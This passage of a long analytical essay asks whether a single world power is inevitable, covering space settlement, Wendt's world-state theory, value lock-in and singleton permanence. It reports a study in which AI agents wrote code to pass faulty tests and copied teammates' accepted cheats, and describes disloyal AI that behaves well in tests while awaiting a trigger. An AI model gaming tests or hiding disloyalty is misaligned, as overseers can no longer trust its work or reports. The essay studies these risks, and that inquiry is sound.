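Defence dominance means that holding territory or power takes far fewer resources than seizing it, which allows weak states to survive beside strong ones. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this kind of advantage, but attackers eventually found ways round them. MacAskill suggests that this cycle could stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. If defence is dominant then, no new weapon will ever overturn it. Defence would also have to stay dominant until then, or one power might conquer the rest first.

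He thinks widespread space settlement could plausibly bring this about. If star systems are extremely hard to attack, whoever first holds them can keep them indefinitely, so the first allocation matters enormously. "Finders keepers" would favour the groups most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would favour the richest. If three blocs divided the stars between them, there might still be three blocs a billion years later.

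Powers could also unify peacefully. MacAskill allows that owners might trade star systems or give them away, and a long series of sales and mergers could leave a single owner. Defence dominance would not prevent this. If the surviving powers had even a small constant chance of agreeing to merge in each millennium, they would almost certainly merge eventually. Plurality can therefore be permanent only if the powers cannot conquer one another and never agree to unite.

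AI could make a country's refusal to unite with others permanent. MacAskill describes how a country might have AI systems enforce its constitution forever, and notes that this could last even in a world with no dominant power, provided the country kept its share of power. The constitution might forbid union with other states. Rulers who never die and can fix their own preferences could have the same effect. The same technologies might make a singleton permanent, so progress in them does not clearly favour either outcome.

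### Settlers beyond common control

Distance could keep the world from unifying even if defence had no special advantage. In their study for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues imagine many independent groups sending waves of settlers in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. They list this, alongside human extinction, as an example of lock-in.

The main physical reason is that nothing travels faster than light. A message from Earth takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. A government on Earth could not learn of a distant rebellion until long after it began. Finnveden and colleagues think that a civilisation could keep in touch across a few neighbouring solar systems, with delays of a few years. If it spread through the Milky Way and on to other galaxies, its most distant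 parts would lose communication with one another.

High speeds also protect people who leave early. Suppose a fleet leaves for a star 100 light years away at 99% of the speed of light, and pursuers follow ten years later at 99.9%. The fleet arrives about nine years before them, which gives it time to build defences.

The world may have only a short time to unify before anyone leaves the solar system. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. He thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion.

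Cosmic expansion will eventually make some of the separation permanent. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies will be within reach. Civilisations in different galaxy clusters could then never unify. But expansion does not separate powers within a cluster, so they could still conquer one another or merge, before or after that point. The result might be many singletons, each supreme in its own region and unable to affect the others. That would vindicate the singleton argument if its claim is only about those of humanity's descendants who can still reach one another, but not if it is about all of them.

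A world that unified before sending out settlers might also stay unified in some sense. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if every expedition sets out with the same stable values, each can keep them without any contact. Two branches that met again could settle their differences by a procedure fixed before they left. Dispersal is therefore a much greater obstacle to unification if settlers leave before the world unifies.

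### Would defence stay dominant?

Nobody knows which side would have the advantage in a war between stars. Finnveden and colleagues, discussing alien civilisations, say the answer depends on the nature of space and the limits of technology. Each side would keep what it had if nobody could threaten occupied territory, but they think the outcome would be hard to predict if invasion or destruction were feasible.

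The fast spacecraft that would make settlement easy are a reason for doubt, because they could also be used as weapons. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light has about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Defenders ten light years away would see the launch only about five weeks before the impact.

Destroying a settlement is easier than ruling it. If every power could wreck the others' homes but could not find all their hidden bases, the threat of retaliation might keep the peace, as it has between nuclear powers. The world would then stay divided even though attacking was easy. But if one power found a way to destroy every rival's means of retaliation at once, it could dictate terms to the survivors.

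Even a large advantage for defenders may not protect everyone. If seizing a star system takes ten times the resources needed to hold it, a power with more than ten times its victim's resources can still win, and it grows stronger with each conquest. This process could eliminate all the small powers without producing a singleton, because two large powers of similar strength are enough to prevent one.

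Attackers might also use persuasion or sabotage instead of force. The distant settlements that MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home. A hostile power could try to send them propaganda or malicious software the same way. These possibilities are reasons to lower any estimate of *b*, but a singleton is inevitable only if *b* is practically zero, and nobody has shown that it is.

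### Why something gets locked in

The strongest reply to people who think the chance of unification may fade away also relies on rival permanent states. The chance can fall permanently only if the safeguards against unification last practically forever, and such safeguards would themselves be a permanent feature of the world.

For the same reason, Finnveden and colleagues treat the world as stabilised once it has permanently lost the chance of reaching other stable states. This can happen without a dramatic event. They describe how a group might secure its position for a few decades, then for a few centuries, with no sharp date at which lock-in occurs. A chance of unification that dwindles over thousands of years could also be a gradual lock-in of this kind.

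The reply is convincing, but it supports only the conclusion that the world eventually reaches some permanent state. In the simple model, the chance of that is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), which is 100% whatever the three numbers are. The chance that the permanent state is a singleton can still be 40%, or less than 1%.

The permanent feature might also be very slight. A thousand powers could fight, trade and change their beliefs forever, with weapons that make world conquest impossible. Almost everything about that world would remain open, except that it would never have a single ruler. That counts as lock-in, but it is the opposite of what the singleton argument predicts. To get from "something gets locked in" to "a singleton forms", a defender of the argument has to show that no divided world can be permanently stable.

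### Wendt's case that only a world state is stable

In a talk titled *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) called a world state "the only stable equilibrium in global politics". If he is right, *b* is zero. His earlier article *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) sets out the full theory, which combines the increasing destructiveness of war with the struggle for recognition.

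States that cannot trust one another compete to develop better weapons, and rivals copy whatever succeeds, so war becomes more destructive. This gives everyone a reason to want a common authority, but Wendt does not think that reason is enough. Nuclear powers can deter each other and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Each state might also be afraid to submit first, even if all would be safer once everyone had.

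Wendt therefore adds the desire for recognition, which people will sometimes die for. Unequal recognition is unstable partly because a master eventually finds a slave's recognition worthless. He describes five stages on the way to equal recognition backed by law.

| Stage | What states grant one another | Why it does not last, according to Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, so any state may conquer another | Conquered peoples break away, or equal rivals wear each other out and agree to mutual recognition |
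| Society of states | The right of each state to exist | Limited wars remain legitimate, and citizens grow less willing to die in them as they become costlier |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | A rogue state may appear, and nobody has a duty to help its victims |
| Collective security | Defence of every member by all the others | Members can still leave, rearm and withdraw their recognition |
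| World state | Recognition that a common power enforces | Outside shocks may interrupt it, but nothing in the system drives it towards collapse |

The stages need not follow in strict order. Wendt accepts that the world can slip backwards, as it did in the Second World War, but he expects every earlier stage to be unstable and every retreat to be temporary. A conqueror who unified the world without recognising the conquered would face revolts until the world divided again.

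Wendt calls the step from collective security to a world state the most difficult in his argument. By that stage war is rare and states protect one another, so it is unclear why they would want anything more. He answers that recognition is not secure while it depends on the goodwill of the powerful. Great powers have the least to gain from giving up their independence, but he expects weaker states and groups to threaten them increasingly as destructive weapons spread. Small states might also combine into new great powers. The existing great powers would eventually think it safer to share authority than to refuse.

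By 2015 Wendt thought the theory also needed a moral argument. He said that a peaceful world of democracies would still fall short of a world state, because each country would keep the right to decide for itself when to use force. He argued that this right contradicts the democratic principle that those in power should be accountable to the people they affect. Iraqis, for example, had no say in the American decision to invade their country. He expects this contradiction to keep such a world unstable. The argument assumes that liberal democracy has already spread almost everywhere, which is a large assumption for a claim of inevitability.

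Permanent defence dominance would weaken Wendt's theory at its most difficult step, which relies on each state's remaining ability to kill its neighbours' citizens and on weak states' growing ability to threaten strong ones. If no power could successfully attack another, people's safety would no longer depend on foreign goodwill. Powers thousands of light years apart might have no dealings, and so nothing to struggle over. In those conditions, the increasing harm from war would give states a reason to stay peacefully divided.

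Wendt considers a permanent balance between two last states implausible, because the number of independent political units has long been falling and he sees no good reason to expect that to stop. But the decline took place while conquest was often feasible. If conquest were no longer feasible, that would be a reason for the decline to stop at two states, or at twenty.

### Shannon's objection about agency

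Wendt helped found constructivism, a school of international relations that treats states' identities and interests as products of their dealings with one another. The political scientist Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accuses him of betraying it. Constructivists hold that people can change the structures they live in, so history may move forward or backward. On this view a world state is possible, but Shannon denies that it or any other political future is inevitable. Shannon also argues that Wendt's theory is inconsistent because it both neglects human agency and relies on it.

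In his exchange with Shannon, Wendt answers that thinking about an end-state can strengthen agency. Doing so makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder progress towards a world state, gives them hope that one will exist, and encourages the belief that collectives can decide their own fate. In his original article, he had already accepted that people could choose the path and the pace. He added that a world state would allow collective choices that separate states could never make.

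Free choice does not by itself refute a claim of inevitability. Suppose each generation freely decides whether to unify, with a 1% chance of deciding in favour. Some generation will almost certainly do so eventually, and if unification is irreversible, one decision is enough. Shannon's objection is much stronger if people can also make an irreversible choice against unification, for example by building defences that no later generation can overcome. Wendt's reply explains how someone can believe in an inevitable world state and still have reason to act, but it does not show that people cannot make a divided world permanent.

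### Is a permanent treaty a singleton?

It is hard to say whether a treaty that machines enforce forever would create a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, and give those systems the military strength to uphold it. If every country signed such a treaty, each would keep its own laws, taxes and customs but could never again use its weapons to attack another country. The world could then be counted as having some two hundred powers or only one.

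Bostrom's two conditions for a singleton are that it is secure against every threat and that it controls the major features of its domain. The treaty meets the first condition because nobody can overthrow it. It meets the second only in part, because it freezes every border but does not restrict taxes.

Looser descriptions of a singleton make it easier to call the treaty one. According to the EA Forum, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent, and LessWrong's *Singleton* allows for diverse forms of organisation within a singleton. Wendt's world state would also let countries keep their armies and run their own economies, and it would not need a single leader, as long as some legitimate common procedure made binding decisions about organised violence.

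A better test is whether the arrangement can make new decisions, because Bostrom defines a singleton as having a decision-making agency. A fixed ban on conquest fails this test, because if somebody invents a dangerous technology that the treaty does not cover, the countries must negotiate over it as separate powers. But a treaty meant to last forever will need interpreting. In MacAskill's design for a permanent constitution, military and police machines consult one central AI whenever the constitution's meaning is disputed or unclear, and he thinks countries could use a similar method for treaties. An AI that makes the final decision on when any weapon on Earth may fire comes much closer to being a singleton, especially if the treaty is vague.

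Labeling treaties of this kind as singletons can change the answer to the whole question without changing any of the futures. In the example where 40% of futures end in a singleton and 40% in permanent plurality, suppose half of the plural futures depend on such treaties. Counting the treaties as singletons raises the singleton's share to 60%, or to 80% if all the plural futures depend on them.

A broader definition therefore makes a singleton more likely and the prediction less informative. The same word would cover a world under one dictator and a world of two hundred countries that have nothing in common except that they cannot fight. If the definition included every stable balance of power, predicting a singleton would mean little more than predicting that some arrangement will become permanent. The concept is also interesting largely because of the idea that a singleton can solve global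 coordination problems, whereas a fixed treaty can solve only those its drafters foresaw. Such a treaty might prevent every war and still do nothing about a wasteful race to claim the stars.

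## Could a singleton last indefinitely?

A singleton run by advanced AI could plausibly last for millions of years, but nobody has shown that every singleton would last that long, or that any could last forever. The argument for inevitability works only if singletons are permanent, because a singleton with even a small constant chance of ending each year would almost certainly end eventually.

### Is permanence part of the definition?

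Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, yet he says only that it "might be perpetually stable". These claims are consistent because a singleton could later lose that ability. A world government that could defeat every rival this century might neglect its defences in the next. It might also keep the ability but decide not to use it. A democratic world republic, for example, could vote to dissolve itself even if nothing threatened it.

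Someone could instead make permanence part of the definition, so that a world government that eventually falls was never a singleton. The second premise is then true by definition, but the first becomes harder to defend. Suppose that a government able to defeat all its current rivals has a 0.1% chance of forming each year, and that one such government in fifty would last for ever. The yearly chance of a true singleton is then 0.002%, and the average wait rises from 1,000 years to 50,000, not counting time spent under the governments that fall. If none of them would last for ever, the chance is zero. Nobody living under a world government could know whether it was a singleton, because that would depend on the entire future.

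The definition of a singleton is clearer if it leaves out permanence, which needs a separate argument. A singleton lasts as long as a single agency stays at the top, even if its leaders, laws and religion all change. Finnveden and colleagues note in their study for Forethought that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting. A world republic, for example, might let its citizens change anything except the ban on independent armies. If they could lift that ban too, and each generation had a 1% chance of doing so, the republic would have an even chance of losing its monopoly on force within 69 generations, or roughly two thousand years.

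### Storing goals without error

Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case that an institution could last. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years. Such an institution would have to preserve an accurate record of its goals, keep its AI systems loyal to them, and stop anyone else from interfering.

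Written documents preserve goals poorly because they don't cover situations their writers never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. The institution could instead store a mind that can answer such questions, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders, and consult it whenever the rules were unclear. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

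A digital mind is a long string of ones and zeros, which error correction can protect. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. Suppose a bit has a one-in-100-billion chance of flipping each day, and the institution wants to preserve a petabyte (8 million billion bits) for a billion years. With one copy, about half the bits will be wrong by the end, leaving only noise. With three copies and a daily reset, about 900,000 bits will be wrong. With five copies, the chance that any bit is wrong is only about one in 34,000.

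Storage could even be strictly permanent. If the institution added two copies each time its age grew tenfold, the chances of error would shrink so quickly that their sum over all time would be tiny. The institution would need hardware and energy for as long as it lasted, but the amount it needed would grow very slowly.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys all its bits at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places. Suppose it has four sites, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of destruction on any given day, and can rebuild a lost site by the next day. The chance of losing all four on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.004%. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe out the record.

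Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be about 63%. Their case therefore depends on an AI civilisation being much harder to destroy than ours. They give good reasons to think it would be. Diseases do not infect computers, and asteroid impacts and giant eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust that kills crops. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep running until the sky cleared.

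### Keeping AI systems loyal

Storing an AI's goals perfectly does not ensure that it will keep acting on them. A system that governs a changing world has to learn new facts, and learning might change what it values. The institution could easily protect those values if they sat in a separate part of the AI's program, but they might be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, as human values seem to be.

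Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving less power to systems that have been learning for a long time and more to those that have barely changed. The institution could often reset routine workers to a thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind and present the evidence to each in a different order. Verdicts that depended on the order would be a warning sign. A researcher might need years of experience, but copies with much less exposure to the subject could check every new design. They could also hear a fair summary of what the researcher now wanted and report anything the original mind would have rejected.

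Voting is very effective against random drift. If each of nine copies independently has a 1% chance of reaching a corrupted verdict, the chance that five or more do so is about one in 80 million.

Some ideas might mislead every copy of an AI system, and a cautious institution could forbid its systems to examine them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and all other social change, so that its AI systems would rarely face a question they had not already considered. This would be the surest protection against drift, but a society that halted change too early would be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable, and the singleton could end then.

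Tests could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well in all of them while waiting for a signal the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever a system receives an unprecedented input, and tools for reading its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for sufficiently transparent AI could develop it.

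### Removing the usual causes of collapse

Governments have usually fallen because of foreign enemies, the deaths of their leaders, new technology or rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues argue that all four would be much less of a threat to a world institution with uncontested military and economic dominance.

Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. A world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in an Econlib post (2005) that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can manage succession. While free countries exist, such a regime has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps to solve the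 problem of succession as the great technological danger.

AI might solve the problem of rulers ageing and dying, because AI systems need not age and medicine might stop ageing in human rulers. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so ending ageing would do little to prolong their rule unless those reasons also disappeared.

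New technology has often changed which values succeed. Farming favoured hierarchies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power would be safe even earlier, because no invention is likely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overthrow it.

A government served by loyal AI systems would not have to fear a coup by its own soldiers and officials. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching everyone would cost several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost per person would drop below $900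 in 8 to 26 years.

The institution would probably not need such complete surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. MacAskill adds that rulers who could design their citizens' preferences would not need to watch them at all, since the citizens would sincerely support the regime.

The main doubt Finnveden and colleagues raise about dominance concerns cybersecurity. A single attack that would do only local damage in a divided world might disable systems across a centralised one. Keeping many identical copies makes this danger worse, because an attacker who can break into one can break into all of them.

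### What is feasible and what would happen

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and dominance solid, but they are somewhat less certain of their argument about loyalty. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for a few million years on Earth, because it could last that long by stagnating completely. If no aliens interfere, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

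Aliens are the exception they consider most likely to upset an established order. Models of how civilisations spread suggest that first contact is probably billions of years away, so it hardly affects the next few million years. But by Bostrom's definition, contact would end a singleton even if both sides were peaceful. Usable energy will also run out eventually, so even a perfectly designed singleton would end, though perhaps too late to matter in practice.

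A more urgent exception is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably loyal to a chosen goal, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues expect people could solve it with enough time and effort. A dominant institution would face an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough for its purposes and it could use slow, expensive methods without worrying about competitors. If AGI becomes widespread before anyone solves the problem, they think misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world. Those systems might form a singleton, but they would need to keep their own successors loyal, and Finnveden and colleagues leave open whether the systems' rule would be stable.

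The case for AI-enabled stability concerns what a determined institution could do. But the singleton argument assumes that every singleton lasts, including a world federation whose members never wanted permanence, distrusted surveillance and kept human officials. AI would not stabilize such a federation unless its members adopted the necessary measures, so a defender of the argument also has to explain why they would.

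### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill explains how a world government could last indefinitely without anyone planning that far ahead. Suppose the leaders of a new world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The process could begin long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

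Leaders would have strong reasons to take each step. During an intelligence explosion, surveillance might be the only way to stop people from making new biological weapons, and it would also protect the government. Finnveden and colleagues point out that society might change so fast that human leaders would need unusual stability just to stay safe for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had built the systems to provide that stability, making it last longer might take little extra effort. If medicine then let them live indefinitely, self-interest alone would be a reason to do so.

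Whether the process is permanent depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose the first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 95% chance of completing each term. After *n* terms it has lasted 10 × (2^*n* − 1) years, and its chance of getting that far is 0.95^*n*. The table compares this government with two more reliable ones.

| Terms completed | Total time | 95% chance of completing each term | 99% chance of completing each term | 5% chance of failing at first, halving each term |
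|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,270 years | 70% | 93% | 90% |
| 10 | about 10,000 years | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | about 10 million years | 36% | 82% | 90% |
| 30 | about 10 billion years | 21% | 74% | 90% |
| 37 | about 1.4 trillion years | 15% | 69% | 90% |

Survival depends heavily on the terms getting longer. If every term lasted 10 years, a 95% chance of completing each would leave 0.15% of governments in power after 1,270 years, compared with 70% in the table. With lengthening terms, about one government in five lasts 10 billion years, longer than the Earth will exist. The chance of survival still tends to zero, because the yearly chance of collapse falls roughly in inverse proportion to the government's age, as in the Lindy effect, which is slightly too slow for permanence. About half of the governments that fail within 10 billion years do so in the first 10,000.

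A government can last forever only if its chances of failure over all future terms have a finite sum, the same test that applies to a falling chance of unification. In the last column they add up to 10%, so about 90% of governments never end. This requires very fast improvement. When each term is twice as long as the one before, just keeping a 95% chance of surviving each term requires halving the yearly risk every term. Halving the chance of failure per term as well requires cutting the yearly risk to a quarter every term.

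Some risks might fall that fast. A government that has destroyed every independent army and learned to deflect asteroids has almost completely removed two dangers, and technological maturity would remove others. But the leaders cannot deliberately reduce a danger they have not noticed. An undiscovered flaw in the AI systems, for instance, might be just as likely to cause disaster in the thirtieth term as in the first, and the thirtieth term lasts more than five billion years. MacAskill claims only that lock-in is likely enough to matter, and his mechanism supports that claim well, but it does not establish the second premise of the singleton argument.

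### Do values drift anyway?

Tomasik doubts that a civilisation could easily fix its goals, partly because they may not be stored in any one place. Future AI might resemble an economy or an ecosystem, where many agents pursue their own aims without an overall plan. A world government could emerge from such a society, but its aims would shift as the population changed. Computers might also speed up these shifts, since anyone can rewrite a program much faster than evolution can change a brain.

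This is a serious objection to the preservation of values, but a weaker one to the idea of a permanent singleton. A world government could replace its whole philosophy every thousand years and still be the only power at the top. Drift would end its supremacy if the government as a whole came to favour breaking up, or if its parts drifted in different directions until some of them wanted independence and had the means to take it. Frequent comparison with a common original is a good defence against the second danger, which is greatest among distant settlements that cannot easily consult one another.

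Self-improvement creates a further risk, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption is about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the risk per rewrite must be less than about one in 20 billion. Mathematical proof could in principle provide such reliability, but Tomasik suspects that a system flexible enough to learn without limit may be too messy for proofs.

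He adds that competition would push AI systems to improve quickly even when this made their goals less secure. A singleton has no competitors, so it could improve slowly or stop. This might make it slower to deal with new dangers, but it would not have to make a billion risky changes to keep up.

Robin Hanson, who has made a similar objection for years, argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not guarantee stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not age either, but it reliably deteriorates as programmers modify it. Tomasik quotes an earlier passage in which Hanson allows that an AI might store its values in a small, protected part of its code. Hanson expects values to drift even then, because competition would shift influence from some AI systems to others.

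Hanson's examples involve organisations with human members, or programs that people keep adapting to new uses. None of these could restart its founders from a backup and ask whether they approved. The examples still show that surviving and keeping values stable are separate tasks, and that an institution would have to work at both.

Hanson's post *Will World Government Rot?* describes how complex systems decay. Changes to a large program tend to make its parts more dependent on one another, which makes further changes harder, until someone rewrites it from scratch. Laws accumulate in a similar way, though the emperor Justinian managed to simplify the Roman code. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, but industries with many competing firms seem to keep growing and innovating. Hanson leaves open whether global governance is more like a single firm or a whole industry.

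Decay might not bring a singleton down, however. A badly run company usually fails because customers prefer a rival, and a badly run state may lose a war. A world government has no rival to replace it, so it could become slow, corrupt and wasteful and still rule for a very long time. Decay would end its rule only if it destroyed the government's ability to suppress challengers or protect against disasters. Hanson later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that the most worrying possibility, which he had previously missed, is a competent world government with bad values.

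### A flaw that every copy shares

Resetting and voting protect an institution from errors that affect its copies separately, but not from a mistake in reasoning that all the copies share. Suppose that a singleton's permanent goal is to make its citizens happy, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that a new way of running their minds would make them twice as happy. The argument is wrong, but a flaw in how these systems reason makes them accept it. Fresh copies of the original mind have the same flaw, so they vote unanimously for the change, and it leaves nobody happy.

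Adding copies cannot solve this problem. If a given decision has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flaw that all the copies share, that chance is the same whether nine copies vote or nine million. An institution that makes one such decision a year would go wrong after a million years on average.

The institution could reduce the danger by using AI systems with different designs, repeating its deliberations under many conditions, and allowing only a few systems to work on new technology. It could even ban philosophy altogether. But it would still need to recognise dangerous arguments, and the systems it used to do this might have the same weakness. Technology and philosophy are also hard to separate, since deciding how to use an invention safely often raises questions about what people should value. If a ban also stopped the singleton from using most of the resources it might have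 put to good use, permanence might be feasible but require too great a sacrifice for anyone to want it.

Most mistakes of this kind would set back the singleton's aims without ending its rule. A government that accidentally made everyone miserable would still be a singleton. A mistake could end its rule only if it led the singleton to disarm, to grant independence to a region that later becomes a rival, or to destroy itself.

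### What today's AI agents do

Researchers can test some of these ideas for the first time on the AI agents of 2026. Anthropic expects some institutions to mix humans and AI, and agents to run others entirely where they are faster or cheaper. It also says that little is known about how agents behave, despite progress in alignment.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether bad behaviour passes from one agent to another. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could honestly fail the test or report the fault, or they could break their instructions by writing code designed to pass it.

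In the first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams that shared a record of earlier work. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights, the stored numbers that determine how they behave, did not change. So an institution could preserve an AI perfectly, and the AI's conduct could still change because of what it had read.

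The result also shows how much a voting scheme depends on the agents' independence. If nine agents each have a separate 7% chance of cheating, a majority will cheat about once in 6,000 votes. If all nine have seen an accepted cheat and each has a 94% chance of cheating, a majority will cheat almost every time.

Resetting the agents worked better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This supports the proposal to restart AI systems often, as long as the institution is careful about what it tells the new copies.

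Catching offenders did not always stop others from copying them. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record copied them, although nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". Even a rejected cheat showed them a method that worked. A long-lived institution might therefore have to hide its failures from most of its AI systems, which would make it harder for them to learn from past mistakes.

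Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, warnings were much less effective, and 82% of agents cheated despite them. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. It did not carry over when the same networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

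The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that undesired behaviour has also spread among agents outside experiments, though it is unclear how strongly, since the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

These findings are only loosely relevant to institutions meant to last for millions of years. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. An agent that copies a trick to pass a test has not necessarily acquired a new goal, and nobody designed these models for extreme stability. A future singleton could spend centuries testing its systems before trusting them with anything important. The experiments are more useful as a warning against assuming that copies of the same AI will fail independently.

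Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so contagion among AI agents is avoidable. But a model that fails 3% of the time could still succeed 84 times in a row, and that failure rate is far too high for a system that must make billions of decisions. Resistance may also depend on the setting. Another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than an OpenAI model did.

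## What follows if singletons can form and also collapse?

If singletons can collapse, a lasting chance of unification makes it almost certain that one will exist at some time, but not that it will last. The world might spend nearly all of its future unified or hardly any of it, depending on how long singletons last compared with how long new ones take to form.

### The share of time spent under a singleton

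Let *p* be the yearly formation hazard and *q* the yearly collapse hazard, the chance that an existing singleton ends that year. Suppose that *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 0.4%. A divided world then waits 1,000 years on average for a singleton, which lasts 250 years on average. A full cycle takes 1,250 years, and the singleton fills 250 of them, or 20%. In general, the long-run share of time under a singleton is

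*p*/(*p* + *q*).

This is also the chance that a singleton exists in any given year in the distant future. If the chance this year is *s*, the chance next year is *s*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *s*)*p*. The first term is the chance that a singleton exists now and survives, and the second is the chance that none exists now and one forms. The chance stays the same from year to year only when *s* is *p*/(*p* + *q*). Otherwise, the gap between *s* and *p*/(*p* + *q*) shrinks by a fraction *p* + *q* each year. In the example, it shrinks by 0.5% a year and halves about every 138 years.

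| Years from now | Chance that a singleton has existed by then | Chance that one exists in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 39% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 20% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 20% |

Over a million years, this world would go through about 800 singletons and spend about 800,000 years divided.

Making the formation hazard *p* a hundred times smaller only delays the outcome if singletons are permanent, but if they can collapse, it also reduces the share of time the world spends under one. If *p* falls from 0.1% to 0.001% while the collapse hazard *q* stays at 0.4%, that share drops from 20% to about 0.25%. If both hazards become a hundred times smaller, the share stays at 20%, but singletons form and collapse less often.

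The hazards might also change from one cycle to the next. After living under a world tyranny, every region might resolve never to submit again. Or the old singleton might leave behind a common language and a body of law that make reunification easier. The share of time spent under a singleton is then the average life of a singleton divided by the sum of that life and the average gap between singletons.

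### Sometimes, usually or for good

"A singleton is inevitable" can therefore mean that one will exist at some time, that one will exist most of the time, or that one will eventually form and never end. The example supports only the first claim, and Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, read literally, is no stronger. A world empire that lasted two centuries and then gave way to a billion years of division would satisfy the hypothesis.

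For a singleton to exist most of the time, the average singleton must outlast the average gap, so *q* must be smaller than *p* if both are constant. This can be true even if every singleton eventually falls and is followed by another. The government described earlier, which has a 95% chance of completing each term, with each term twice as long as the one before, is certain to fall eventually. But its average lifespan is infinite, because a few such governments last enormously long. If the gaps between them averaged 1,000 years, the chance that one was in power in a given year would rise towards 100% over time.

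A final singleton, on the other hand, does not require every singleton to be permanent. Suppose one new singleton in fifty never ends and the others last 250 years on average. With a gap of 1,000 years before each one, a permanent singleton arrives after about 62,000 years on average, unless the world reaches some rival permanent state first. A defender of the inevitability argument can therefore drop the premise that singletons never end and assume only that each new one has at least some fixed chance of never ending. As with the chance of unification, doubt about whether permanence is possible does not count as such a chance.

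### A model in which every hegemony falls

In *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models* (2016), the economists Levine and Modica study systems that stay in one state for a long time and then switch abruptly to another. Their main concept is resistance, roughly the smallest number of rare events that can take a system from one state to another.

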